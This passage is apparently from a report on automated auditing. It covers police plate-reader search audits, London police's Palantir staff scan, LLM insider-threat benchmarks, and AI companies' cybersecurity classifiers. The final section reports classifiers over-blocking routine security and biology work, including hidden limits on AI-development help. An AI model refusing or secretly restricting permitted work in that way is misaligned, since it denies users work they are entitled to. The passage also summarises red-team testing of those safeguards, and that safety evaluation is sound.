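Flock also maintains that misuse is rare. In *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?*, Flock (2026) compares the publicly reported cases with more than 140,000 monthly users. Using the Post's count of 46 Flock cases, that is about one officer in 3,000. At that rate, a department would need about 15,000 users to expect the five cases found in Albany, a city of roughly 70,000 people. Albany is in the news because it found misuse, so it may be worse than most, but the comparison still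 suggests that public reports include only some of the misuse. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns against the cameras, has counted well over 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, including wrongful stops as well as stalking.

Before Audit Assistance existed, misuse often came to light by luck. An officer in Orange City, Florida, searched for his former girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in 2024, and for her parents' plates at least 39 times. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that a colleague noticed the searches as the two sat in their patrol cars. Audit Assistance should catch such repeated searches more reliably.

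### Misuse that does not stand out

A single improper search can do as much damage as a hundred, but it is hard for a pattern detector to spot because officers search for unfamiliar plates all day. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a San Jose officer who, according to police officials, looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The department dismissed him. Hot lists may create a similar gap, because an officer who adds a car to one gets continual reports of its movements without running more searches. Published descriptions of Audit Assistance mention only searches, so it is unclear whether the software also examines these lists.

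Comparing officers with their own agency also means that the software will treat a questionable practice as normal if it is common there. Buford City Schools in Georgia has its own police, and EFF found that they ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of the agency's searches overall and three-quarters of its searches in early 2026. A residency check there would therefore be less unusual than a search for an armed robber's car.

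The school district openly defends the Buford searches as protection against residency fraud, while EFF considers them a huge invasion of families' privacy. EFF also found 26 agencies that had used the system for noise complaints. A legislature or city council, not software, has to decide which of these purposes are acceptable. The auditor can then compare searches with a written list instead of with local habit. Missouri's governor took a small step in this direction by ordering officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and agencies to audit searches monthly.

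The same weakness applies if private misuse is widespread within a department. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job after 192 improper searches told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. The police chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. The officer had a motive to spread the blame, but if he was right, a detector that learned from Niceville's log would have learned from his colleagues' misuse too. Comparing each department with others of similar size and work would reduce this risk, unless misuse was widespread in those departments too.

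### When the administrator is the offender

Audit Assistance sends its alerts to supervisors in the same agency, and Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports that a lockout lasts until an internal review. This depends on the people in charge being honest. In Braselton, the suspect was the police chief. He made many searches, concentrated on two people and often in the middle of the night, so the software would probably have flagged them. But the alert might have gone to him or to someone who worked for him.

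Other senior officers have also been suspected of misusing Flock. A police chief in Kansas lost his job after a state body alleged that he had used it to track a former partner. In Idaho, a county sheriff looked up his wife's car several times a day for weeks after a prosecutor filed a complaint about him. He later resigned and said he had been checking the system's reliability. The state attorney general brought no charges. In Milwaukee, according to a criminal complaint, an internal-affairs detective was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock when a separate inquiry found that the detective had misused it too.

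An administrator who has done nothing wrong may still want to protect a friend or avoid a scandal. Marking an alert as legitimate takes much less effort than investigating it, and may leave no sign that anything was wrong. None of these cases involves an administrator who suppressed an alert from Audit Assistance, but such a case would be hard to discover from outside. A department may report no violations because its officers are honest, because the detector misses misuse, or because the chief doesn't want to know about it.

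Flock could reduce the risk by sending alerts about administrators to someone outside the agency, such as a state investigator. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, resisted such a role in 2025, saying "I don't think it's our job to police the police." By August 2026 he spoke of an obligation to set the standard, and wanted states to require audits and impose harsher penalties. The reported changes still leave the agency to review each case.

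The most effective outside check for victims has been Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs police have released under public records laws and lets people look up their own plates. The Braselton chief had told his former girlfriend that he looked her up only once, but she learned from the site that he had done it hundreds of times. Flock says the site endangers officers and the public, and has pressured the companies that host it. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, the company has also severely limited the information in its audit logs. The redaction error suggests that Flock has a real privacy problem to solve, since the logs can expose the people police searched for. But the limits also make it harder for a woman stalked by a police chief to find out that he is searching for her.

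## The London police scan of staff records with Palantir software

Flock's software examines one log of searches on one system. In spring 2026, London's Metropolitan Police audited its own staff far more broadly, using software from the US company Palantir to combine records on tens of thousands of people. The force was looking for misuse of police computer systems, as well as corruption, sexual offences, abuse of the shift roster and poor office attendance. Managers chose what the software would look for, so they were responsible for any overreach.

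### How the force combined its records

In October 2025, after a BBC undercover documentary about the London police, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, promised to use data better to spot bad behaviour. Matt Jukes (2026), the deputy commissioner, wrote in *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, a letter to the mayor's policing office, that the force had failed several times to join up its staff records. The force hired Palantir for a three-month pilot, which it then extended.

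The software drew on sickness records, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints, Feldman reported for the radio station LBC in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified*. The force also used shift rosters and the second jobs officers had declared. According to Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026), which examined the force's data protection assessment, the pilot covered about 90 data sources and more than 50,000 current and former staff. The data included health information and criminal offence records.

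Palantir's product, Foundry, brings staff records together, and algorithms search them for patterns and anomalies. The software does not appear, from public descriptions, to be an agent that investigates on its own initiative. In at least one case, though, AI also analysed the contents of a work phone. Staff in the force's professional standards department decided what to do about each finding.

The pilot had been running for months when the department held a week-long operation in April to act on what the software had found. Feldman mistakenly describes the pilot itself as week-long.

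Officers did not know about the operation beforehand, and Computer Weekly reports that the force had not consulted its workforce about the pilot. However, the force had publicly confirmed in February, two months before the operation, that it was working with Palantir and looking at sickness, absence and overtime, according to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*.

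### What the operation found

The Metropolitan Police announced the results by type of misconduct. The table gives these figures, with the number of arrests taken from a later version of the statement.

| Suspected misconduct | Action taken | People |
|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime, including sexual offences, fraud and misuse of police systems | Arrested | 3 |
| The same | Suspended and investigated for gross misconduct | 2 |
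| Abuse of the shift roster for personal or financial gain | Assessed for misconduct or gross misconduct | 98 |
| The same | Prevention notice, a form of warning | about 500 |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | Investigated for gross misconduct | 12 |
| The same, suspected but uncorroborated | Prevention notice | 30 |
| Breach of the home-working policy by senior officers | Assessed for misconduct | 42 |

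Some reports say the force arrested two people and others say three, because the number rose. The first version of the statement listed two arrests, with more to follow. The version in Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (27 April 2026) gives three.

Two other widely repeated totals are harder to confirm. Feldman reported 615 warning notices, 598 of them for roster abuse, and 100 investigations for gross misconduct. Neither the 615 nor the 100 appears in the force's statement. The 598 is the sum of the statement's two roster figures, but 98 of those officers faced a misconduct assessment, which is more serious than a warning. The prevention notices in the statement add up to about 530. The force did not say how many of the 98 were investigated for gross misconduct, so the number of those investigations remains unclear.

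Feldman also wrote that hundreds of officers were "facing the sack". That seems exaggerated, since more than three-quarters of the roughly 690 people in the table received only a prevention notice. Feldman said the 42 senior officers had falsely claimed to be working on site, but the force accused them of "serious non-compliance" with the attendance policy, which doesn't necessarily involve lying.

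### From sexual offences to home working

Serious crime is the best justification for such an intrusive search. An officer who uses the job to obtain sex can do terrible harm, and the victims may be too frightened to complain. Rowley said the pilot let the force look for patterns of misconduct instead of relying mainly on complaints, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). Yet fewer than 1% of the people in the table were in the most serious category, and 87% were listed because of the roster.

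The force has a reasonable argument for pursuing the lesser cases too. Roster abuse can amount to taking public money, and managers who discover it can hardly ignore it. Rowley called it "soul destroying" for frontline officers to see colleagues scam the system for extra days off. Senior officers who ignore the attendance policy undermine their own authority to enforce rules.

But the force probably could not have justified assembling health records, complaints and expenses for 50,000 people just to check who was coming to the office, since door records and rosters would have been enough. When operators collect data to find the most serious offence and then search it for lesser ones too, they never have to justify the lesser searches. It would be fairer to decide which records are worth searching for each kind of misconduct, and search only those.

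Whether the attendance cases exceeded the official purpose depends on how broadly one reads it. UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026) reproduces the contract notice, which listed professional standards work, back-office reporting, and a test of whether the software could find patterns and support "officer-led decisions". In April the force said it was looking for "potential standards, welfare or cultural concerns". Office attendance fits that description, but so does almost anything an employee might do wrong, so the purpose sets no practical limit on the people running the search.

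In its data protection assessment, the force acknowledged that personal "data is used for additional purposes not originally specified." The force also acknowledged that it was giving Palantir additional data to support "more holistic views". Its data protection officer warned that the amount of data conflicted with the principle of using only what is relevant and necessary.

The pilot may also be extended to civilian staff. The PCS union, which represents them, said the force had informally told it of plans to monitor its members as well (Colbert and Osborne-Crowley, 2026, *New fears over spread of Palantir’s influence*). Jukes cited the pilot's success as a reason to buy a much larger system to analyse intelligence and crime data.

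### When separate records become suspicious together

Police Professional's *Watched, not led* says that a complaint, a pattern of absence and a vetting concern may each look insignificant but together "tell a very different story". This is the main reason to combine datasets. The force gave the example of an officer who rarely comes to work and has declared a second job. A declared job is not misconduct, and the absences may have a good explanation, but together they raise the question of whether the officer is working elsewhere on police time.

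This check is better at finding officers who followed the rules on declarations than those who didn't. Someone who hides a second job has no entry in the register for the software to match, so the check could miss the worse offender. Staff could also learn from it that declaring things is risky.

Combining records also changes what staff can expect when they give information to their employer. For example, an officer reports a back injury to get sick leave, and uses a pass to open a door. Even if the force already held each record lawfully, as it says, the officer gave them to different people for different reasons and had no reason to expect the professional standards department to read them together.

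In February the force said evidence suggested a correlation between high levels of sickness, absence or overtime and failings in standards and behaviour. Even if the correlation is real, it may be weak evidence about a particular officer, because overtime also rises when a team is short-staffed and a long absence may follow an assault on duty. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, warned that the software could mistake sickness or workload pressure for wrongdoing.

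The force says spotting warning signs earlier also lets it offer support. But staff who know their sickness records may lead to a disciplinary inquiry have a reason to hide illness, which would make the records less useful for helping them.

More datasets also allow more checks, and wrongful flags add up across checks just as they do across repeated audits. If the software ran 20 independent checks that each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent staff, about 18% of innocent staff, or 9,000 out of 50,000, would be flagged at least once. Real checks overlap, so the total would usually be lower. The force has not said how many checks it ran. Requiring several warning signs before anyone investigates would reduce false positives but miss an offender who shows only one.

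### How thresholds make suspects

The home-working policy requires operational officers to spend 80% to 100% of their working time in the office. The force said some of the 42 senior officers spent less than 40% of their time there, but did not say how far below the requirement an officer had to be before it opened a case.

The result can also depend on what counts as attendance. Suppose door records show a chief inspector in a police building on 74 of 100 working days, and she spent eight other days in meetings at a council office. Her attendance is 74% if only the door records count, and 82% if the meetings do too. She would be a suspect only at the lower figure.

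In the roster cases, the force has not explained why it assessed 98 officers for misconduct but only warned about 500 others. Jukes wrote that the pilot had uncovered 7,000 anomalies "which may indicate error or manipulation". Error and manipulation can look the same in the data. An officer who moves a rest day to claim extra pay may leave the same entry as one who moves it because a manager asked.

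One of the warned officers told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the notice included a day of annual leave that the officer had booked for their birthday but cancelled to sit a work-related exam. The officer said a basic investigation would have quickly shown this. The account is anonymous and covers only one of the days in the notice, so it doesn't prove the whole warning was wrong. But if it is accurate, nobody checked an explanation that was probably in the force's own records.

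The force says its software supports professional judgement and does not replace it. It is hard to tell how much judgement went into each case, because the force has not said how long reviewers spent on a case or how many flags they rejected. A low rejection rate could be a sign of automation bias. If the department reviewed all 598 roster cases during the operation, it would have had to handle about 120 a day for five working days, though it may have started earlier or had enough staff to do this properly.

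The force also issued 30 prevention notices, a form of warning, over suspected Freemason memberships that it described as uncorroborated. Jukes said the evidence of undeclared associations in some cases included activity on police devices. Software that infers membership of a lawful organisation from activity on a work phone can easily flag an officer who is only curious about it or has a relative who belongs.

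### The dispute over surveillance

The Metropolitan Police Federation's *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers* describes "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking" that could follow officers on rest days and at home. The Federation, the London branch of the officers' staff association, had known for several weeks that the force planned to upgrade its device-monitoring software, but says nobody told it that the upgrade would include Palantir's AI. It advised members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work devices off duty, warned of damage to trust and morale, and said it would consider legal action over officers' right to a private life.

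Jukes told a London Assembly committee in May that officers were not under any "additional surveillance in the workplace". On this account, the force had only combined data it already held. The force's April statement does not mention continuous location tracking, and the Federation has not published technical evidence of it. But investigators used device monitoring alongside Palantir's software, and Jukes described the new platform as an "always on 'discovery' tool" that could identify wrongdoing. A force that starts to search all its existing data continuously is watching its staff more closely, even if it collects no new data.

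The force kept the operation secret because officers with warning of it might have deleted evidence. That is a good reason to conceal an inquiry into a suspected sex offender, but a weaker reason not to tell the whole workforce which kinds of records the force would combine and which rules it would enforce. For example, announcing an attendance check in advance would probably have improved attendance.

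Mistrust may also make the monitoring less accurate. One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley of a plan to keep a new work laptop in the garage, in a bag that blocks its signals. Cautious officers could also look like guilty ones, because a device that often stops sending signals could look like an anomaly.

### What has happened since

In the most prominent known outcome, the force dismissed the head of its Special Constabulary, a body of volunteer officers, in October 2026. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that he had used his police phone to photograph intimate images that a woman had sent to his personal phone as WhatsApp pictures that disappear after one viewing. He sent the copies to himself and deleted them from the police phone, but investigators found out using device monitoring and Foundry. The case supports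 the force's claim that the operation could expose serious misconduct by powerful people. But if he had made the copies on his own device, the force's records might have contained no trace of them.

The number of wrongly flagged staff is unknown. The force has not published how many of the April cases it dropped, how many it upheld, or how many prevention notices it withdrew. Most errors may never come to light, because a warning can stay on file without a misconduct hearing to test the evidence. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether the scan was lawful.

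It is also unclear how well anyone tested the system before relying on it. According to an entry of 12 March in the data protection assessment, about five weeks before the operation, even a basic version was not yet available for testing. Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary of committee proceedings, records Jukes as saying that the force had tested the technology for accuracy and for fairness across demographic groups. The force has not published the results.

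Outside scrutiny has mostly concerned how the force bought the software. The first contract cost £489,999, just below the £500,000 at which the force needs approval from the mayor's policing office. In May 2026 that office blocked a separate £50 million contract for a larger system because it found a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules, which the force disputed. Palantir challenged the decision, arguing that the office had wrongly considered the company's "values and ethics", according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026). Palantir settled the claim in October, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*.

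Despite this dispute, the mayor's office in June let the staff-monitoring pilot continue for 12 months while the force looks for a long-term supplier. The price is £1,959,996, exactly four times that of the first contract, according to the award notice listed in Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*. The same month, a Home Office minister was asked whether the force had updated its data protection assessment to cover the extensions and additional data. She replied that the Home Office does not review such assessments, as Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026) records.

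On 2 December, the head of Palantir UK told the London Assembly's police committee that the pilot was still running. At the same hearing, the human rights group Liberty said that freedom of information requests were not revealing enough about how police use AI (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). The force had already refused to answer Computer Weekly's questions about incomplete security controls and about what would happen to Palantir's data from the pilot once it ended.

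## Language models as insider-threat investigators: the OrgForge-IT benchmark

London's police used software to find patterns in staff records and left people to decide what each pattern meant. An AI auditor built on a language model can attempt some of that interpretation too, by reading an employee's logins, messages and file transfers and writing a verdict on whether the person has done something wrong. Meta has published no error rates for the agents that investigate its own staff, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from simulated companies.

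Security teams call the problem insider threat, which *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes as people using their authorised access to harm their organisation, knowingly or not. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious insiders, careless ones, and masqueraders, who are outsiders using a stolen login. A masquerader's actions appear in the log under an innocent employee's name, so an auditor has to notice the misuse and also work out who was using the account.

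### A simulated company with three offenders

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated a company over 51 days to test how well language models investigate insider threats. An ordinary program determined every fact, such as who logged in and when, and language models only wrote the text of messages and emails. The logs and the answer key come from the same simulation, so they can't contradict each other. Of the 2,904 records in the test, 106 are part of the simulated misuse.

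Three employees behave normally at first and then go wrong:

- Jordan is careless and, from day 5, leaves passwords or access keys in the descriptions of code changes.
- Tasha is disgruntled. From day 10, she sends passive-aggressive messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' work tickets.
- Jax is malicious. From day 18, Jax copies internal files in bulk, emails company information to a private address and deceives colleagues, all while keeping a deliberately neutral tone in messages.

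Ten models played the auditor, each in three stages:

1. In the baseline stage, the model reads records from before the misuse began and flags anyone who looks unusual. Every flag is a false positive.
2. In triage, it reads the log seven days at a time and escalates anyone who shows at least two warning signs. A separate scan looks for single serious errors, such as an exposed password.
3. In the verdict stage, it gets the full history of each escalated employee, including their Slack messages. It returns "innocent", "suspicious" or "likely threat", and either of the last two counts as an accusation.

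The main scores cover only Tasha and Jax, and all ten models accused both of them.

### Blaming the victim of a stolen account

On day 19, Jax phoned a colleague, Chris, and 17 minutes later someone logged in to Chris's account. The scenario imitates "vishing", or voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving away a password or login code. An auditor that examined only Jax's records would have missed the login because it was recorded under Chris's name.

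All ten models connected the call to the login. This was easier than it would be in a real company, because the simulated login record had fields that linked it to the call and gave the number of minutes between them. Deciding who was responsible was harder, and eight of the models named Chris as a suspect. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 123B cleared him.

The login after the call differed from Chris's usual ones in several ways:

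| | Chris's usual logins | Login after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Device | iPhone or Android phone | Mac |
| Network | The company's | A home connection |
| Extra confirmation | Push notification or text message | One-time code from an app |

These differences alone would not clear Chris, because people buy new laptops and work from home, and a dishonest employee might deliberately use an unfamiliar device. The stronger evidence is that his known device kept logging in from the company network that day, and he was active in Zoom and the company's ticket system as usual. One person could hardly have been running both sessions, and the phone call explains how someone else could have got in.

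Some of the models that accused Chris had noticed this evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that all his other logins that day came from his known device on the company network, but called him suspicious anyway. DeepSeek v3.2 labelled him both a victim of social engineering and suspicious. Mistral Large and GLM-5 made a worse mistake by listing social engineering among Chris's own behaviours, as though he had been the attacker.

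DeepSeek may have answered as it did partly because none of the three available verdicts meant "someone has stolen this person's account". A security team would want an alert about the account, and "suspicious" was arguably the closest option. A better form would ask for separate verdicts on the account and its owner, so that the company could immediately end the suspicious session and reset Chris's login without starting a disciplinary case against him.

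The results also depended on how Flynt worded the instructions. With a conversational version that left out the list of behaviours to look for, Opus and Devstral still cleared Chris, but Opus, Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost credit for connecting the call to the login. Opus lost it despite describing the attack correctly, because the scoring program accepted only set phrases.

### Why the verdict score misleads

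The benchmark summarises each model's verdicts in an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that accused Tasha, Jax and Chris had a recall of 100% and a precision of two-thirds, for a score of 0.80. A model that accused only Tasha and Jax scored 1.00. Because the calculation includes only two real offenders, the whole gap between the eight models and the best two comes from their verdicts on Chris.

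The models also differed much more in how many innocent people they suspected along the way than in their scores. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80, but DeepSeek wrongly escalated 1 of the 48 innocent employees and Llama escalated 39. Llama sent 41 people to the verdict stage to catch two offenders, then cleared 38 of the 39 innocent ones. By then it had read the full work history and Slack messages of most of the company. Clearing people at the end doesn't undo that intrusion, and in a real company staff might have to check many of those cases themselves.

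Even the result of 1 in 48 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%. In a company with 10,000 innocent employees, that could mean anywhere from about 5 to 1,100 false positives. Seven of the ten models had this same result, so the benchmark can't show which of them would wrongly flag the fewest people in a large organisation.

It is also unclear whether this one error is separate from the Chris case. For most models, Chris was the only innocent person escalated at triage, and the published counts of wrongly flagged people are the same for the baseline and triage stages.

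Flynt alone designed the simulated company, the offenders' behaviour and the scoring, and tested the models on only that one company. Real employees do odd things for reasons that no simulation includes. Newer models have since been released, and they may be better at clearing people like Chris. Llama's 39 false positives are too many to be due to chance, but the ranking of the better models could easily change in another simulated company with different offenders.

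### Offenders the rules cannot catch

Jordan's mistake shows how a sensible rule can produce a false negative. Exposing a working password can let an attacker into the company, but triage requires two kinds of warning sign and this is only one. A model that follows the rule must therefore leave Jordan out, even if it identifies the danger. The separate scan for serious errors is meant to catch such cases, but the main scores exclude its results. If they had included Jordan and the mistake had been missed, the top score would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.80.

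Flynt argues for different thresholds for different kinds of threat. An exposed password should be enough by itself to escalate a case, while a late login should need support from other evidence. Lowering the threshold to one sign for everything would be a poor solution, because it would also escalate everyone who once logged in late at night.

A seven-day window can also hide a slow theft. Jax copied files to a local folder, compressed them into an archive, then moved the archive to a cloud folder or a removable drive. If one window ends on day 7 and the next starts on day 8, a thief who copies the files on day 7 and compresses them on day 8 leaves only one warning sign in each window, and neither triggers an escalation. Overlapping windows would fix this for a three-day theft but not for a two-month one.

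This failure didn't occur in the benchmark because Jax showed so many other warning signs that every model escalated the case. All ten reconstructed the theft once they had the complete history. A patient thief who did nothing else suspicious might never have triggered an escalation, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would catch careful offenders.

Judging people by the tone of their messages has a similar weakness. GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder detected Tasha's resentment but missed Jax's deliberately flat tone. An auditor that relies on tone may therefore rate an honest employee who complains openly as a greater threat than a thief who stays polite.

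### The CERT dataset and Chimera

Most research on detecting insider threats relies on the CERT dataset, a collection of simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers logins, emails, file access, web browsing and removable devices. One version has 2,000 employees, of whom 99 are malicious, and about 80 million log entries. Flynt points out that CERT includes neither social engineering nor the detailed login records that cleared Chris, so it can't test whether a model would blame the victim of such an attack.

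Yu and colleagues found that existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT, but only 0.83 on their own simulation, Chimera. In Chimera, language-model agents play the employees of a 20-person technology company, finance firm or medical institution for a simulated month. They hold meetings, send emails and write documents, while malicious agents carry out 15 types of attack alongside their normal work.

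The drop suggests CERT is too easy. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, its creators generated innocent activity by random sampling, which makes that activity far more predictable than in a real office. A detector tested on CERT may therefore seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would in practice. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (2026), a systematic review, also found that the choice of dataset version and inconsistent testing had inflated published results. Chimera's activity is more varied, but Flynt warns that when language models invent events as well as text, the resulting records can contradict each other.

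Some tests on CERT don't include any innocent people. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had one language model summarise the risks in each group of ten log entries and another decide whether the sequence looked malicious. The best version's F1 score was 11.4 percentage points higher than that of an earlier system, which had caught all the misuse but raised too many false alarms. All the innocent activity in the test came from the 99 offenders' logs, so the test measures how well the models distinguish an offender's misuse from the same person's ordinary work, but not how often they would accuse an honest colleague.

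A detector can also score people partly on who they are, rather than only on what they did. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained language models on the records of CERT employees with no known misuse. The worse a model predicted the text describing a person's day, the more suspicious it scored that day. The text included the person's place in the organisation and simulated personality traits. When the score counted all the text, a day of misuse outscored one of the same offender's normal days about 68% of the time. This rose to 85% when the score counted only the person's activity.

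The profile still affected the activity score. When Angdembay replaced the profile in a day's record with another person's, the trained model predicted the same activity less well. So two people could do the same thing and only one of them be flagged. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a job title can help explain why someone opens a payroll file.

An explanation of the flag may not help the accused person much either. Angdembay examined internal patterns in the model that were more active on days of misuse and so might seem to explain an alert. Removing them worsened the model's predictions, but no more on days of misuse than on comparable normal days. The model used these patterns, but they weren't specific to misconduct.

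### Suspicious models in other tests

Other experiments also found models that catch nearly all misuse but flag far too many innocent events. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested two models on 385 artificial system-log messages, four of which showed a threat. Both models found all four in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged 35 to 42 of the 381 harmless messages, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. Precision was about 9% for Sonnet and 2% for GPT-4o. Sonnet had also helped to generate the messages, which may have given it an advantage.

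Llama 3.3 70B was also over-suspicious outside Flynt's company. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with the same instructions on a sample from CERT. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 each caught about 99% of the malicious logs, but Llama wrongly flagged 64.4% of the innocent ones, compared with 2.2% for DeepSeek-V3. An organisation that compared only their recall would see almost no difference.

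*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios built from computers' activity logs. The models had to tell attacks from false alarms and trace what an attacker had done. In one set of logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both identified all five attacks, but Gemini also flagged 116 of 145 harmless log sections, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Unusual file or program names and bursts of activity often caused the false alarms. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

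Larger models weren't always better in these tests. GPT-5 mini did as well as GPT-5 on those logs, but in Flynt's benchmark only the largest of the three Claude models cleared Chris. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on a related task, analysing security incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than their predecessors, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

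### Results from real companies

The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses RedChronos, a system in which language models vote on whether a log entry is dangerous. Li and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that it cuts the logs that security staff need to analyse by about 90%. They give no error rates for its use at the company, so readers can't tell how many real threats the staff no longer see. The voting also brought no measurable benefit on CERT, where the system's published scores were identical to those of the best single model.

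In serious cases, RedChronos can lock an employee out of the company's internal network before passing the case to a person. If it made the same mistake as the eight models that accused Chris, the victim of an attack could lose access to his work. Cutting off a stolen account is often right, but the company would need a quick way to restore the owner's access.

Google has published more informative results for Facade, an anomaly detector it has used since 2018. Facade isn't a language model. It learns which documents, data tables and internal websites people with particular jobs and colleagues normally use, then ranks employees by how unusual their access is. It ignores unusual access if several people in similar jobs did something similar around the same time, since they probably had the same work-related reason.

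In a test with 15 simulated attackers, Kantchelian and colleagues found that investigating the ten highest-ranked people each day would catch three or four attackers, assuming that investigators recognise every attacker they examine. Google has more than 100,000 employees and accepts low recall to keep false positives manageable. Even so, ten investigations a day would add up to 3,650 a year, presumably mostly of innocent people.

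Facade can't detect someone who misuses files closely related to their own job, much as the hospital software couldn't detect snooping by a doctor who had an appointment with the patient. Facade also depends on misuse being rare in the records it learns from. When the researchers added copies of the simulated attack to its training data as normal activity, it could still detect the attack after four copies, but with 256 it did worse than picking events at random.

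OpenAI reportedly uses a language model to investigate leaks to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the model a news article. The model searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the leaked information, then suggests possible sources by showing who had access to it. This can narrow a search, but if 40 people could open a document and one of them leaked it, the other 39 also become suspects because their work gave them access. It is unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

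A later article, *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026), reports that OpenAI's models contributed to a criminal case by analysing data from a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, and that the FBI arrested an engineer in October 2026. The allegations are unproven, and the article is inconsistent about what the AI did. It says both that the company used its models to find the device and that security staff discovered it during a routine sweep of the room.

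## AI companies' classifiers and identity checks for cybersecurity users

An AI auditor looks for people who misuse data they can already access. AI companies have to decide earlier, before they grant access, who can use their models for dangerous work, because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in. The company is the resource owner, its customers are the requesters, and the guarded resource is the model's ability to help with this work, but most of the harm from a wrong approval would fall on third parties.

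Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use two layers of control. Classifiers, which are AI systems separate from the main model, examine each request and block those that look dangerous, but they have little information about the user. Verification programmes check who a user is and what work they do, then loosen the limits for those who pass, without examining particular requests.

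### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strict classifiers, and a small group of organisations that defend important software got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity limits lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

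The classifiers covered the early steps of an attack, such as scouting a network, and the break-in itself. In an internal test with the fallback switched off, they stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade them. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none. These results suggest that the classifiers rarely missed harmful requests, at least simple ones.

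Security staff soon complained about false positives. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, often triggered a fallback. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

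Lee had probably run into Anthropic's policy rather than a malfunction. Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) that its general models had safeguards that "block most cyber work". The company now lists incident response among the jobs for which a user may need verification.

Biology users fared worse at first. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. People who asked about laboratory results or symptoms could therefore get an answer from the weaker model.

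Anthropic also limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models, and at first it hid those limits from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made them visible after complaints and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know about a limit can't contest it, and they may mistake a restricted answer for the best the model can do.

### What the 5% figure measures

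Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so the practitioner in SecurityBrief US was wrong to call it a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all Fable users, most of whom never ask about security or biology.

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions involve honest security work, and the classifiers redirect all 30, along with 15 others, to a weaker model. The overall rate would be 4.5%, which is within Anthropic's figure even though every defender was redirected. To know how often they would be redirected, defenders would need the rate for their own kind of work.

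Anthropic has also used "false positive" in two senses. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". But Anthropic intends its classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls those blocks false positives too. A rate based on the first definition would leave out a large share of the refusals that defenders complain about.

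### Why Anthropic chose to block too much

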